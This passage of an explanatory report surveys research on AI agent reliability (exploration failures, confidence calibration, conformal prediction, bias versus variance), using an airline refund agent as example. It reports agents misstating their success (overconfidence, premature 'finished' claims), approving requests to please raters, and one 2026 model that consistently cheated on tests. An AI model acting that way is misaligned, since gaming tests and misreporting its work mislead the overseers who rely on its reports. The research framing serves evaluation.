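The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and do(a) marks an action that the model chose itself. The mistaken update has an extra factor, P(a | θ), the chance that the expert would choose box a if the prize were in box θ. That factor is appropriate when the expert chooses, but only the observation should count when the model chooses without knowing θ. Suppose the model chooses box 1 and has observed nothing yet because the box is still closed. The mistaken update gives box 1 a probability of (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1, while the correct update leaves it at 0.5.

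In this example, looking inside the box corrects the error at once, but the error can last much longer when results are noisy. Ortega and colleagues modelled a choice among five options, where the best pays off 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries option 3 and gets nothing. Under the correct update, the probability that option 3 is the best falls from 20% to about 8%. Under the mistaken update, it rises to 33%, because the model treats its own choice as the expert's recommendation, which outweighs the bad result.

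Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds with each update. Two of the three runs with the mistaken update settled on a wrong option, while all three with the correct update ended up mostly choosing the best one. Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes lead to new ones, looks similar but can occur even when nothing is hidden from the model.

These calculations use a probability model that the researchers wrote by hand. They also invented their language model example, in which a fast-food assistant keeps offering cheeseburgers after the customer has said the menu is tacos. The analysis therefore shows how imitation can go wrong, but not how often today's agents make this mistake. The researchers expect the error to be small when the model can observe most of what the expert knew, and large when the situation is ambiguous.

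### Which kinds of training remove the error

Collecting more recordings doesn't help. If the model chooses box 2 where the recorded expert chose box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The developer can't substitute a recording that starts with box 2, because the prize may have been somewhere else that day. Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem that can be solved only with further assumptions about what is hidden. Foster and colleagues' favourable results on behavioural cloning don't cover this case, because they assume that the agent can copy the expert exactly.

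Training works if the expert corrects the model's own attempts, as in DAgger, and knows the hidden facts while doing so. The model's own choices during training are guesses, so it learns that they carry no information about those facts. DAgger was designed to address unfamiliar states, a problem that shrinks as a model gets better at predicting the expert. However well it predicts, a model trained only on recordings still mistakes its own choices for evidence about the hidden facts.

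Reinforcement learning can also avoid the error, because its mathematics treats an action as an input that the agent sets, so the factor P(a | θ) never appears. A model trained on the results of its own actions loses reward whenever it relies too heavily on a lucky guess. This is a reason to expect a smaller problem in current agents than in models that only imitate text, although the training covers only the situations the developer includes.

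An airline may have a simpler remedy, which is to record each supervisor's approval in the booking system and let the agent read it. The two updates would then give the same answer, because the observation would reveal the hidden fact.

### Exploration and regret

A model that treats its own choices correctly remains uncertain until it sees results, so it has a reason to try different options. Researchers call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which is choosing whatever has worked best so far.

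Suppose refunds to foreign cards often fail, and the agent can send each one through either of two payment services. Service A works 50% of the time and service B 70%, but the agent doesn't know this. Researchers call such a problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine, and they call the options arms. The regret after T refunds is

T × μ* − Σ μ(aₜ),

where μ(aₜ) is the success rate of the service used for refund t and μ* is the success rate of the better service.

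An agent could try each service once and then always use the one with the better record. There is a 15% chance that A works on its first try and B fails. The agent will then never go back to B, because A's average will stay above zero while B's stays at zero. After 100 refunds it has used A 99 times, each time averaging 0.2 fewer successful refunds than B would have, so its regret is about 20. More refunds won't correct the mistake, because the agent learns nothing more about B.

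A standard remedy, the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), adds a bonus to options that the agent has rarely tried. In a common version, it chooses the option with the highest value of

average result + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of attempts so far and n is how many of them used that option. Suppose that after four refunds, A has worked in two of three attempts and B has failed in its only one. A scores 0.67 + 0.96 = 1.63, and B scores 0 + 1.67 = 1.67, so the algorithm tries B again. As the evidence grows, the bonuses shrink and the better service wins.

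Most refund work needs little exploration of this kind, because the right action is already in the rulebook and an agent should not cancel a trip just to see what happens. But the agent still has to look for information. If a search by email finds one booking, it may need to check for a second before deciding which trip the customer means. Exploration matters more for agents that debug software or run experiments, where nobody knows the right action in advance.

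### GPT-4 and the five buttons

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems. The models' weights stayed fixed, so they could learn only "in-context", from the history in their prompts. In the main problem, one of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%, and each run usually lasted 100 rounds.

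The researchers varied whether the prompt presented the buttons as advertisements, hinted that the model should explore, summarized past rounds instead of listing them, asked for written reasoning, or asked for a probability for each button instead of a single choice. Only GPT-4 explored adequately, and only with one prompt, which included the hint, asked for written reasoning, and summarized how often the model had pressed each button and each button's average payout.

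In most of the other combinations, the model often stopped pressing the best button. In five of ten runs with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed it in the second half of the game. The same happened in 48% of runs with an algorithm that always exploits, and in 2% with UCB. When GPT-4 had to give probabilities, it instead kept pressing all the buttons about equally often and made little use of what it had learned.

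These failures didn't show up in the total payouts. On a scale where always pressing the best button scores 1 and never pressing it scores 0, the median score over 100 rounds was 0.63 for the basic prompt and 0.47 for the successful prompt. An agent that commits early does very well when it picks the right button, and with only ten runs, a few lucky runs can dominate the result. When the researchers extended the game to 500 rounds, the basic prompt fell well behind the standard algorithms.

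GPT-4 also did better with the summary than with the full list of rounds. In longer tests of 40 runs each, it abandoned the best button in 3% of runs with the summary and 12% with the full list. A few lines of code can summarise five buttons, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that deciding what to summarise is much harder in a complicated environment. These models are now several generations old, so the results mainly show what kinds of failure to look for.

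### Knowing the right choice without making it

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of such failures in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The first cause was greediness, or favouring the best of the few options already tried. When they reasoned in writing, with ten buttons and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models did most of their exploring in the first ten rounds and then stopped.

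The smallest model also copied whatever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action brought little reward. When Schmied and colleagues filled the history with repetitions of one action, the smallest model chose that action 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest. Larger models mostly stopped copying but were still greedy. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the copying comes from training on text, because researchers have seen similar behavior in models that imitate recorded actions.

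The third failure is a gap between knowing and doing. The researchers asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the score of each button and then act on the scores. Its reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when the reasoning was correct, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.)

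The paper defines greedy and right choices so that they can differ only when the right choice is a button the model has never pressed. An agent that ignores one untried button for 40 rounds can therefore count as failing 40 times. The 58% probably reflects a persistent tendency to avoid untried buttons more than it reflects separate mistakes.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models on their own reasoning, with the payouts as rewards. Regret fell for both models. The smallest model tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons, and when the history contained few repetitions, it chose the most frequent action 35% of the time instead of 70%. When the history contained many repetitions, it still often copied the most frequent action. The researchers report that training also narrowed the gap between knowing and doing, but they give no figure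 for the remaining gap in the main text.

Simpler changes were at least as effective. Adding a small training reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Making the agent try every button once at the start helped most. It brought the largest model close to UCB without any training, which suggests that the models could use the information once they had it.

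Imitation also worked when the expert was the UCB algorithm. After training on UCB's recorded choices, the smallest model had about the same regret as the algorithm. UCB chooses using only results that are also in the model's input, so the error in the two-box example can't arise. A model can therefore learn to make good decisions by prediction if the demonstrations contain exploration and the reasons for it are visible.

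### What pretraining text leaves out

*Understanding and Enhancing Sequential Decision-Making and Alignment in Foundation Models*, an August 2026 Virginia Tech dissertation, argues that pretraining text includes finished solutions far more often than the failed attempts that preceded them. A published proof, for example, rarely includes the approaches that didn't work. A model trained on such text tends to continue confidently with one approach, and seldom tries an alternative or takes back a mistaken step.

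According to the dissertation, these behaviours are present in models but underrepresented. Its methods first bring them out with prompts that contain a worked search, including dead ends, and then train the model on examples and with reinforcement learning. In one application, the model learns to withdraw an unsafe passage as it begins to write it and to continue from the last safe point. Withdrawing text works only if nobody has acted on it yet.

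If this account is right, models should explore much better with a little help. Schmied and colleagues' results support it, since the largest model did nearly as well as UCB once it had tried every button. But helping a model try options is different from helping it act on what it knows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives three possible reasons for a gap between knowing and doing, in a discussion of how models reason about other people's beliefs. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or it may have the right information but not connect it to its choice of action. A better prompt could fix the second problem but might not fix the third.

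### Whether newer models still fail

The failures persist in many models from 2025 and 2026, but no longer in all. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple strategies beat the tested models on every task and at every limit on attempts. In one task, the agent had to find the highest point of a hidden landscape. Models often found a small peak early and made most of their remaining attempts near it. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose between two other agents for each of 50 jobs. They usually committed to one within the first few jobs, often the worse one.

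Unlike ordinary bandit algorithms, language models can also be misled by the names of the options. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three options with fixed payouts of 75, 50 and 25. In some runs the names were random codes. In others they were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either matching the payouts or with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table shows regret when the options were clothes to recommend, from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

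| Agent | Random codes | Correct names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With swapped names, OLMo chose the worst option every time. The payouts had no randomness, so trying each option once would have shown which was best. Gemini did about as well as UCB in most conditions, but its regret rose to 0.56 when misleading names drew on knowledge about clothing. Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences mean little. Warning the models about misleading names helped in some cases, but by very different amounts.

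An airline's agent also chooses among named tools. If a slow, outdated search tool is called "priority_search", the agent may keep using it despite poor results. A test in which every tool has a fitting name wouldn't reveal this, because the agent could score well without learning anything from the results.

In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed budget for simulated laboratory tests with noisy results. Three models retested candidates too much, using most of the budget on it, while one trusted single readings too much on an artificial set of candidates. On that set, every model made a worse final choice than a basic scripted strategy. The models that retested too much did so less when given a list of untried candidates, and two of them then chose much better on real protein data.

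### Frontier models in an unfamiliar world

The most capable systems do better when they can run experiments. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on an invented programming language with a partly wrong manual. For example, a program that should print 100 according to the manual prints 127. Each system could make up to 48 tool calls to run test programs, then had to solve 70 new tasks without tools. In the best of its three attempts, Claude Opus 5 went from solving 3.8% of tasks to 89.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from 11.0% to 88.1%. When systems got extra turns to think but could not run programs, none scored above 11.0%, so the gains came from the experiments.

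Nine of the ten systems also did better when they chose their own experiments than when they received the experiments from their best attempt, which suggests they chose tests to suit their current hypotheses. This is strong evidence against the claim that models trained on text can't explore.

Results varied widely between attempts. Claude Opus 5's three attempts ended between 49.0% and 89.0%, and Kimi K3's between 5.7% and 79.0%, although the systems used nearly all their tool calls every time. A company that saw only the best attempt would be badly misled about what to expect from the next one.

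Some of the gap between knowing and doing also remained. When a system had correctly stated every rule a task required, it solved the task 73.4% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 21% for Gemma 2, because writing a program from several unfamiliar rules is harder than pressing a button. In a second invented world, based on formal logic, systems that received the complete rules solved between 95.7% and 100% of tasks, so they had little trouble using what they knew. Systems that had to explore on their own solved at most 81.0%.

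Newer models don't always explore more. *SpatialWorld* (2026) compared GPT-5 with the later GPT-5.4 on 609 tasks in simulated homes, streets and cities. GPT-5 solved 78 and GPT-5.4 solved 40. About a third of GPT-5.4's failures came from declaring the task finished too early, and nearly half came from giving up. In failed attempts, GPT-5 took a median of 22 steps and GPT-5.4 took 11.

Reinforcement learning may contribute to such behaviour, depending on what it rewards. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), Qwen3-4B discovered 28.5% of important places, objects and states when exploring freely, but only 18.8% after being trained to complete tasks. Schmied and colleagues' training had the opposite effect, probably because their bandits gave higher rewards to agents that found better buttons, whereas a model that trains on familiar tasks can earn its reward by going straight to the answer.

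### Following the reasoning into the wrong action

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the gap inside gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small, fully visible grid. The researchers used the model's internal activity to estimate where it represented itself as being, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much value it lost by not taking the action that was best according to those estimates. The average loss was 0.47 when the model had to act at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned.

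Reasoning therefore seems to narrow the gap between what the model represents and how it acts, but not to close it. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain. The inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's choices in new positions, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions, so some of the apparent gap may be error in the estimates. There is more direct evidence of a gap in three cases where the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still walked into it.

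The researchers also copied the beginning of the model's reasoning about one position into its input for another. The model then gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the action that suited the copied reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the action it had originally chosen for the current position. This resembles the error that Ortega and colleagues described, since text the model had written influenced its choice more than the evidence did. But the whole grid was visible, so hidden information can't explain the result.

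*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated Schmied and colleagues' button test on Qwen2.5-7B. When the model's reasoning was correct, it acted on that reasoning 41.6% of the time before being trained as an agent for reading scientific papers, and 50.3% after. But its reasoning was correct in only 13.7% of steps before training and 16.5% after, so for this small model, incorrect reasoning was a bigger problem than failure to act on correct reasoning.

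### What the results mean for the four views

People who expect trust to come from better models can point out that greater size nearly eliminated copying in Gemma 2, and that the best systems of 2026 learned most of an unfamiliar language from their own experiments. They would expect training that rewards exploration to remove much of the remaining failure. GPT-5.4's early stopping is evidence against the simpler view that a company only has to wait for the next model.

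For people who want reliability measured separately, the most important result is how much performance varies between attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' scores show that an average can look good even when half the runs are stuck on the wrong option. Tests should therefore report how often an agent abandons the best option, and should include misleading names.

Components outside the model already help with exploration. A program can keep a tally of results, list the untried options or make the agent try each one once. A shield that only blocks forbidden actions wouldn't make the agent explore, since using the worse payment service breaks no rule. It could, however, limit exploration to safe actions.

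The people who work with the agent often know things that are missing from its records. If clerks write down why they made an exception, an agent that learns from them is less likely to repeat the exception where the reason doesn't apply. A model can also state the right choice and then make a different one, so a clerk who approves refunds should check the proposed action as well as the explanation.

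An airline could compare these remedies by giving successive models the same problem with several simulated payment services. It would test each model with and without a tally and a list of untried services, and with both fitting and misleading service names. If newer models find the best service in nearly every run without help, better models are enough. If they still need the list, the airline should build it into the scaffold. If success still varies widely between runs, the airline should test any model repeatedly before relying on it.

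A second test would look for the error in the two-box example. One of two services is down in both versions of the test. In the first version, the transcript shows that a clerk who could see the status page chose service A. In the second, it shows that the agent chose A at random. The model is then asked for the probability that A is working. The correct answer is 100% in the first version and 50% in the second. The airline should also watch what the agent does next, because a model that answers 50% may still tell the customer that her money is on its way.

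## Whether a model can tell when it is about to fail

An agent that sometimes chooses badly would still be useful if its confidence dropped beforehand. The airline could let it handle the requests it was sure about and send the rest to a clerk. For this to work, the agent's confidence has to help predict whether it will succeed, and the airline has to receive it before any money moves. Agents in recent tests were mostly overconfident, and their confidence was often only slightly better than chance at separating successes from failures. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can guarantee a success rate even when confidence scores are poor, but the agent will then ask for help very often.

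### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose an agent handles ten refund requests, gets seven right and states a confidence of 70% for every one. Its confidence is calibrated, because requests with a stated confidence of 70% succeed 70% of the time. Researchers measure calibration by sorting N cases into groups with similar confidence and computing the expected calibration error,

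ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in group b. All ten requests fall into one group, and its success rate equals its average confidence, so the error is zero. Even so, a clerk has no idea which three refunds to check.

Discrimination is the ability of confidence scores to separate successes from failures. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

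AUROC = (pairs in which the success has the higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

Seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs. All of them are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random guesses.

The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome,

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where cᵢ is the confidence in case i and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. The table compares the first agent with another that states 95% for the seven requests it gets right and 30% for the three it gets wrong.

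| | Always states 70% | States 95% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.125 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The second agent is less well calibrated but far more useful, because a clerk who checks every request below 50% will find all three mistakes. Poor calibration is also easier to repair. With enough records, the airline can replace each stated confidence with the past success rate of cases given that confidence, but no such adjustment can separate cases that all received the same number.

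If an agent states confidence c and its true chance of success is p, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². This is lowest when c = p, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. But the first term depends only on how often the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and always states 95% has an excellent Brier score of about 0.05, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone tell which attempts will fail.

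### The Princeton results

Rabanser and colleagues define their predictability score as one minus the Brier score, and they also report its two components, calibration and discrimination, separately. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The researchers suspect that developers have trained their models to be better calibrated, but they can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods private.

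Faulty tests can make an agent look overconfident. If the answer key is wrong, an agent can solve a task, report high confidence, and still be marked as failing. When the researchers restricted τ-bench to its verified airline tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, mostly because calibration improved.

The team asked agents for their confidence only after each run. The results therefore show how well agents judge finished work, which is useful if a clerk can still correct it. They don't show whether an agent would have given a warning before issuing the refund.

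### Why many steps make it harder

A model's estimate of whether it will complete a whole task has to account for its doubts about earlier steps, but multiplying the confidence at each step can give the wrong answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a coin toss. Suppose a task has two steps and each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% at each step is calibrated. Multiplying gives 25% for the task. But the true figure is 50% if both steps succeed when a single coin toss lands heads, and zero if one step needs heads and the other needs tails.

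For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. At a refund desk ρ is probably positive, because an agent that opens the wrong booking will also get the amount wrong. Multiplication would then make the agent look less reliable than it is. It goes wrong in another way if the agent can retry a failed step, since one failure then no longer spoils the task.

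*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares three simple ways to summarize an agent's confidence over a run: the last step, the average and the weakest step. If the agent's confidence over three steps is 95%, 40% and 90%, these give 90%, 75% and 40%. In one of the paper's tests, a ReAct agent had a calibration error of 0.306 with the last step, 0.286 with the average and 0.255 with the weakest step. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead uses past runs to learn how to convert the token probabilities of a whole run into a single confidence.

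A doubt early in a run may also disappear once the agent looks further. If it can't tell which of two bookings the customer means, it can open both. Lin and colleagues give similar examples, such as repeating a query to an unreliable service or checking a conflicting search result against another source. In these cases, low confidence is a reason to gather more information, and calling a clerk would waste the clerk's time. If only the customer knows the answer, the agent has to ask the customer.

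Warnings can also come too late, since a drop in confidence after the agent has cancelled a trip can't prevent the cancellation. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that the most useful quantity is the gain from intervening now instead of letting the agent continue. If two runs each have a 30% chance of failure, but one agent is about to read a record and the other is about to cancel a booking, the clerk should go to the second agent first.

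In tests of four models, with runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict the outcome better than the step number alone. Averaging over the whole run also hid overconfidence that appeared only late, when an agent at a refund desk is most likely to take irreversible actions.

### Asking before, during and after a run

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models were not generally better at making this distinction, although the Claude models improved from one version to the next.

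They then tested whether the models could act on their predictions. Each model received a series of nine contracts, which it could accept or decline. It earned $1 for completing a task and lost $1 for failing. It had an even chance of being able to do each task, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

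Experience helped some of the models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and earned almost nothing. Sonnet hardly got better at ranking the tasks, and its gains came mostly from declining more of them. A model that is only modestly good at telling which tasks it will fail can therefore still make better decisions by acting more cautiously. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in these two experiments so that a model could not solve a task before predicting whether it would succeed.

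In a third experiment, ten models worked on real software problems from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new prediction after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 100 harder software problems and had a second agent, built on the same model, estimate the first agent's chance of success. Before the run, the second agent saw only the problem and the existing code. After the run, it also saw the finished solution.

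| Model | Actual success rate | Average prediction after the run | AUROC before the run | AUROC after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All three models were slightly better at distinguishing successes from failures before the run than after it. With 100 tasks, the individual differences were not statistically significant, but the researchers suggest that seeing a plausible solution raises the reviewer's confidence. In one case, the agent initially estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the solution, it estimated 82%, but the solution failed.

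Predictions during the run were no more helpful. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. A company that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped some that were going to succeed as well as some that were going to fail.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 and Claude's from 0.37 to 0.24, at a little over twice the cost per task. For GPT, the prompt lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. A standard statistical adjustment of the original estimates reduced the error to 0.01 but couldn't improve their ranking, so the adjusted estimates were much like those of the agent that always states 70%. For Claude and Gemini, Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell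 more on failed solutions, which is what a clerk needs, but this difference could also have been due to chance.

### Training confidence on the final outcome

Training may help agents that don't assess themselves well unprompted. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model state its confidence at every step of simulated household tasks, then used reinforcement learning to reward each statement according to how close it was to the run's final outcome.

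Four versions of this training raised the AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Over all steps, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that drop came from the model learning that it usually fails, which lowered its average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The success rate on the tasks stayed at about 20%.

Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task to find out what the model had learned. The AUROC for this comparison was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no clear gain. The model had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts. In a second environment, a text adventure, training improved the model's ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones during the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run.

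Knowing which tasks will fail is still useful, but the airline could probably learn from its own records that the agent handles group bookings badly, and write a simple rule. If the agent could tell when a particular attempt was going wrong, which such a rule can't do, the scaffold could restart that attempt before it did any damage.

Hathidara also found that, across all steps, the step number alone predicted the outcome at least as well as the trained confidence did. Over the first three steps, the step number was no better than chance, so the trained confidence's gains there reflect a real ability to predict the outcome.

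### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Conformal prediction uses past cases to work out how cautious an agent must be, and does not require the agent's confidence to be accurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo.

Suppose someone asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on it. The model writes four possible actions, labelled A to D, and the software adds E for an option not on the list. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which action is right, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that action's score. Scoring letters avoids the problem that a whole sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

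Before using the robot, the developer collects a calibration set, which consists of past cases in which a person has marked the right action. For each case, the developer calculates

κ = 1 − score of the right action,

so κ is high when the model gave the right action little probability. With N cases and a permitted error rate of ε, the threshold q is the value of κ in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

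when the values run from smallest to largest. The brackets mean "round up". For 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest value.

If a new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its κ is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case it is no larger than q.

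In the new case, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 1 − q, and these actions form the prediction set. If q is 0.85, the minimum score is 0.15. When the plastic bowl scores 0.60 and the metal one 0.25, both stay in the set, so the robot asks the person to choose. When the plastic bowl scores 0.90, only that action is left, so the robot takes it. The set contains the right action at least 90% of the time, and the person will pick it if the robot asks, so the robot does the right thing in at least 90% of cases.

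### From one step to a whole sequence

A 90% guarantee at each step would be too weak for a longer task, because over ten independent steps the chance of keeping the right action every time would be only about 35%. The steps are also not independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

Ren and colleagues solved this by treating a whole sequence as one case. A past sequence's score is the lowest score the right action received at any step. If the right actions scored 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the sequence scores 0.4 and its κ is 0.6. The developer finds q from these sequences as before and applies the same minimum score at every step. A sequence's score meets the minimum exactly when the right action's score does at every step, so the guarantee covers the entire task, although the robot sees only one step at a time.

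They tested this with a robot arm that sorted food according to a simulated person's preferences. The target was a success rate of 75%, and the arm completed 74% of its 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked for help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. An AI agent that needed a clerk's help this often would save an airline little work.

A robot using a weaker model still meets the guaranteed success rate by asking for help more often. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time with either of two models. It asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters regardless of the options they labelled. Better models should therefore need less help to reach the same success rate.

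### What the guarantee covers

The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, although it chose the right plan 87% of the time. The guarantee applies to the choice of action, and it assumes that the robot can carry out that action and that the person who answers is right. If a clerk approves whatever the agent lists first, the guaranteed success rate no longer holds.

The guarantee is also an average over all new cases. Suppose 5% of refund requests are group bookings. An agent with a permitted error rate of 10% could get all of them wrong, along with about 5% of the other requests, and still meet its target. To protect those customers, the airline would have to calibrate the agent separately on group bookings. The basic guarantee also averages over the calibration sets the developer might have collected. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases and a stricter threshold so that the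 target would hold for 99% of such sets.

Most importantly, new cases have to resemble the calibration cases. An airline that calibrates its agent in a quiet month can't rely on the threshold during a storm, when customers ask for different things. Weighted conformal prediction, one of several methods for handling such changes, gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. This works if the airline knows, for example, that weather cancellations have doubled, but not if it has rewritten its refund rules and the old answers are now wrong.

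Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the permitted error rate after every case:

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − errₜ),

where ε is the target, γ sets the speed of adjustment and errₜ is 1 if the right action was missing from the set and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, one error lowers the permitted rate from 10% to 9.1%, which makes the agent ask more often. A case without an error raises it to 10.1%. Over a long period the error rate approaches the target however the cases change, but it can be much higher for a while after a sudden change. The method also needs to know promptly which decisions were wrong, and an airline may not find out for months.

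### When self-assessment would be good enough

How reliable the agent's confidence must be depends on what a mistake costs. If a wrong refund costs $300 and a clerk's check costs $5, the agent should act alone only when its chance of being wrong is below 5/300, or about 1.7%. To be 95% confident that a group of requests meets this standard, the airline would need to audit about 180 of them and find no mistakes. In Hathidara's experiment, even after training, the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence came from runs that succeeded only 56% to 66% of the time. The model was small and the tasks were hard for it, but none of these studies shows an agent meeting such a standard.

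An airline could test its agent by recording the agent's confidence just before each payment or cancellation. Clerks would then audit a random sample at every level of confidence, including the highest. The airline would compare the agent's confidence with a simple rule based only on the type of request and the number of steps so far. The agent's confidence is worth using if it leads to fewer wrong refunds than the rule does when each is used to refer the same number of requests to clerks.

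The airline should also have the agent attempt the same simulated requests many times, to see whether its confidence drops in the attempts that fail. The airline should fix the threshold in advance and repeat the comparison after a storm or a change to the rulebook. If confident mistakes become more common, it should send more requests to clerks until it has recalibrated the agent on new cases.

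## Whether failures are random slips or the pursuit of a wrong goal

If an agent's confidence doesn't reveal its mistakes, an airline can still catch some of them by having several copies vote, as long as the copies don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five copies wrongly approves a fifth of the requests it should refuse. If the mistakes are random, the majority will wrongly approve only about 6% of those requests. But if training rewarded high ratings, every copy might approve a request whenever the customer threatens a bad review. If all five copies approve the same fifth for this reason, the majority will still wrongly approve 20%.

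Researchers disagree about whether random slips or wrong goals will matter more as agents improve. On ordinary test questions, models' errors vary more from run to run when the models reason for longer. But one of the strongest models of mid-2026 cheated on some tests so consistently that random error can't explain it. To stop an agent from pursuing a wrong goal, developers have to change what its training rewards.

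### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea that more intelligent systems fail in ways that serve no single goal. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose an airline owes a customer $420. One agent refunds $400 in half of its runs and $440 in the other half, so its average is right. Its bias is zero and its variance is 20² = 400. Another agent refunds $440 every time, so its variance is zero and its squared bias is 400. The two have the same mean squared error, but averaging many runs corrects only the first agent's error.

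Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance,

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error,

with both sums taken over all the questions in a test. It is 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second. Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and ran it on the same question, generally at least 30 times.

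The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. They also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. For multiple-choice questions, their main formula used logarithms of the probabilities, but squared errors gave similar results.

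### Longer reasoning and larger models

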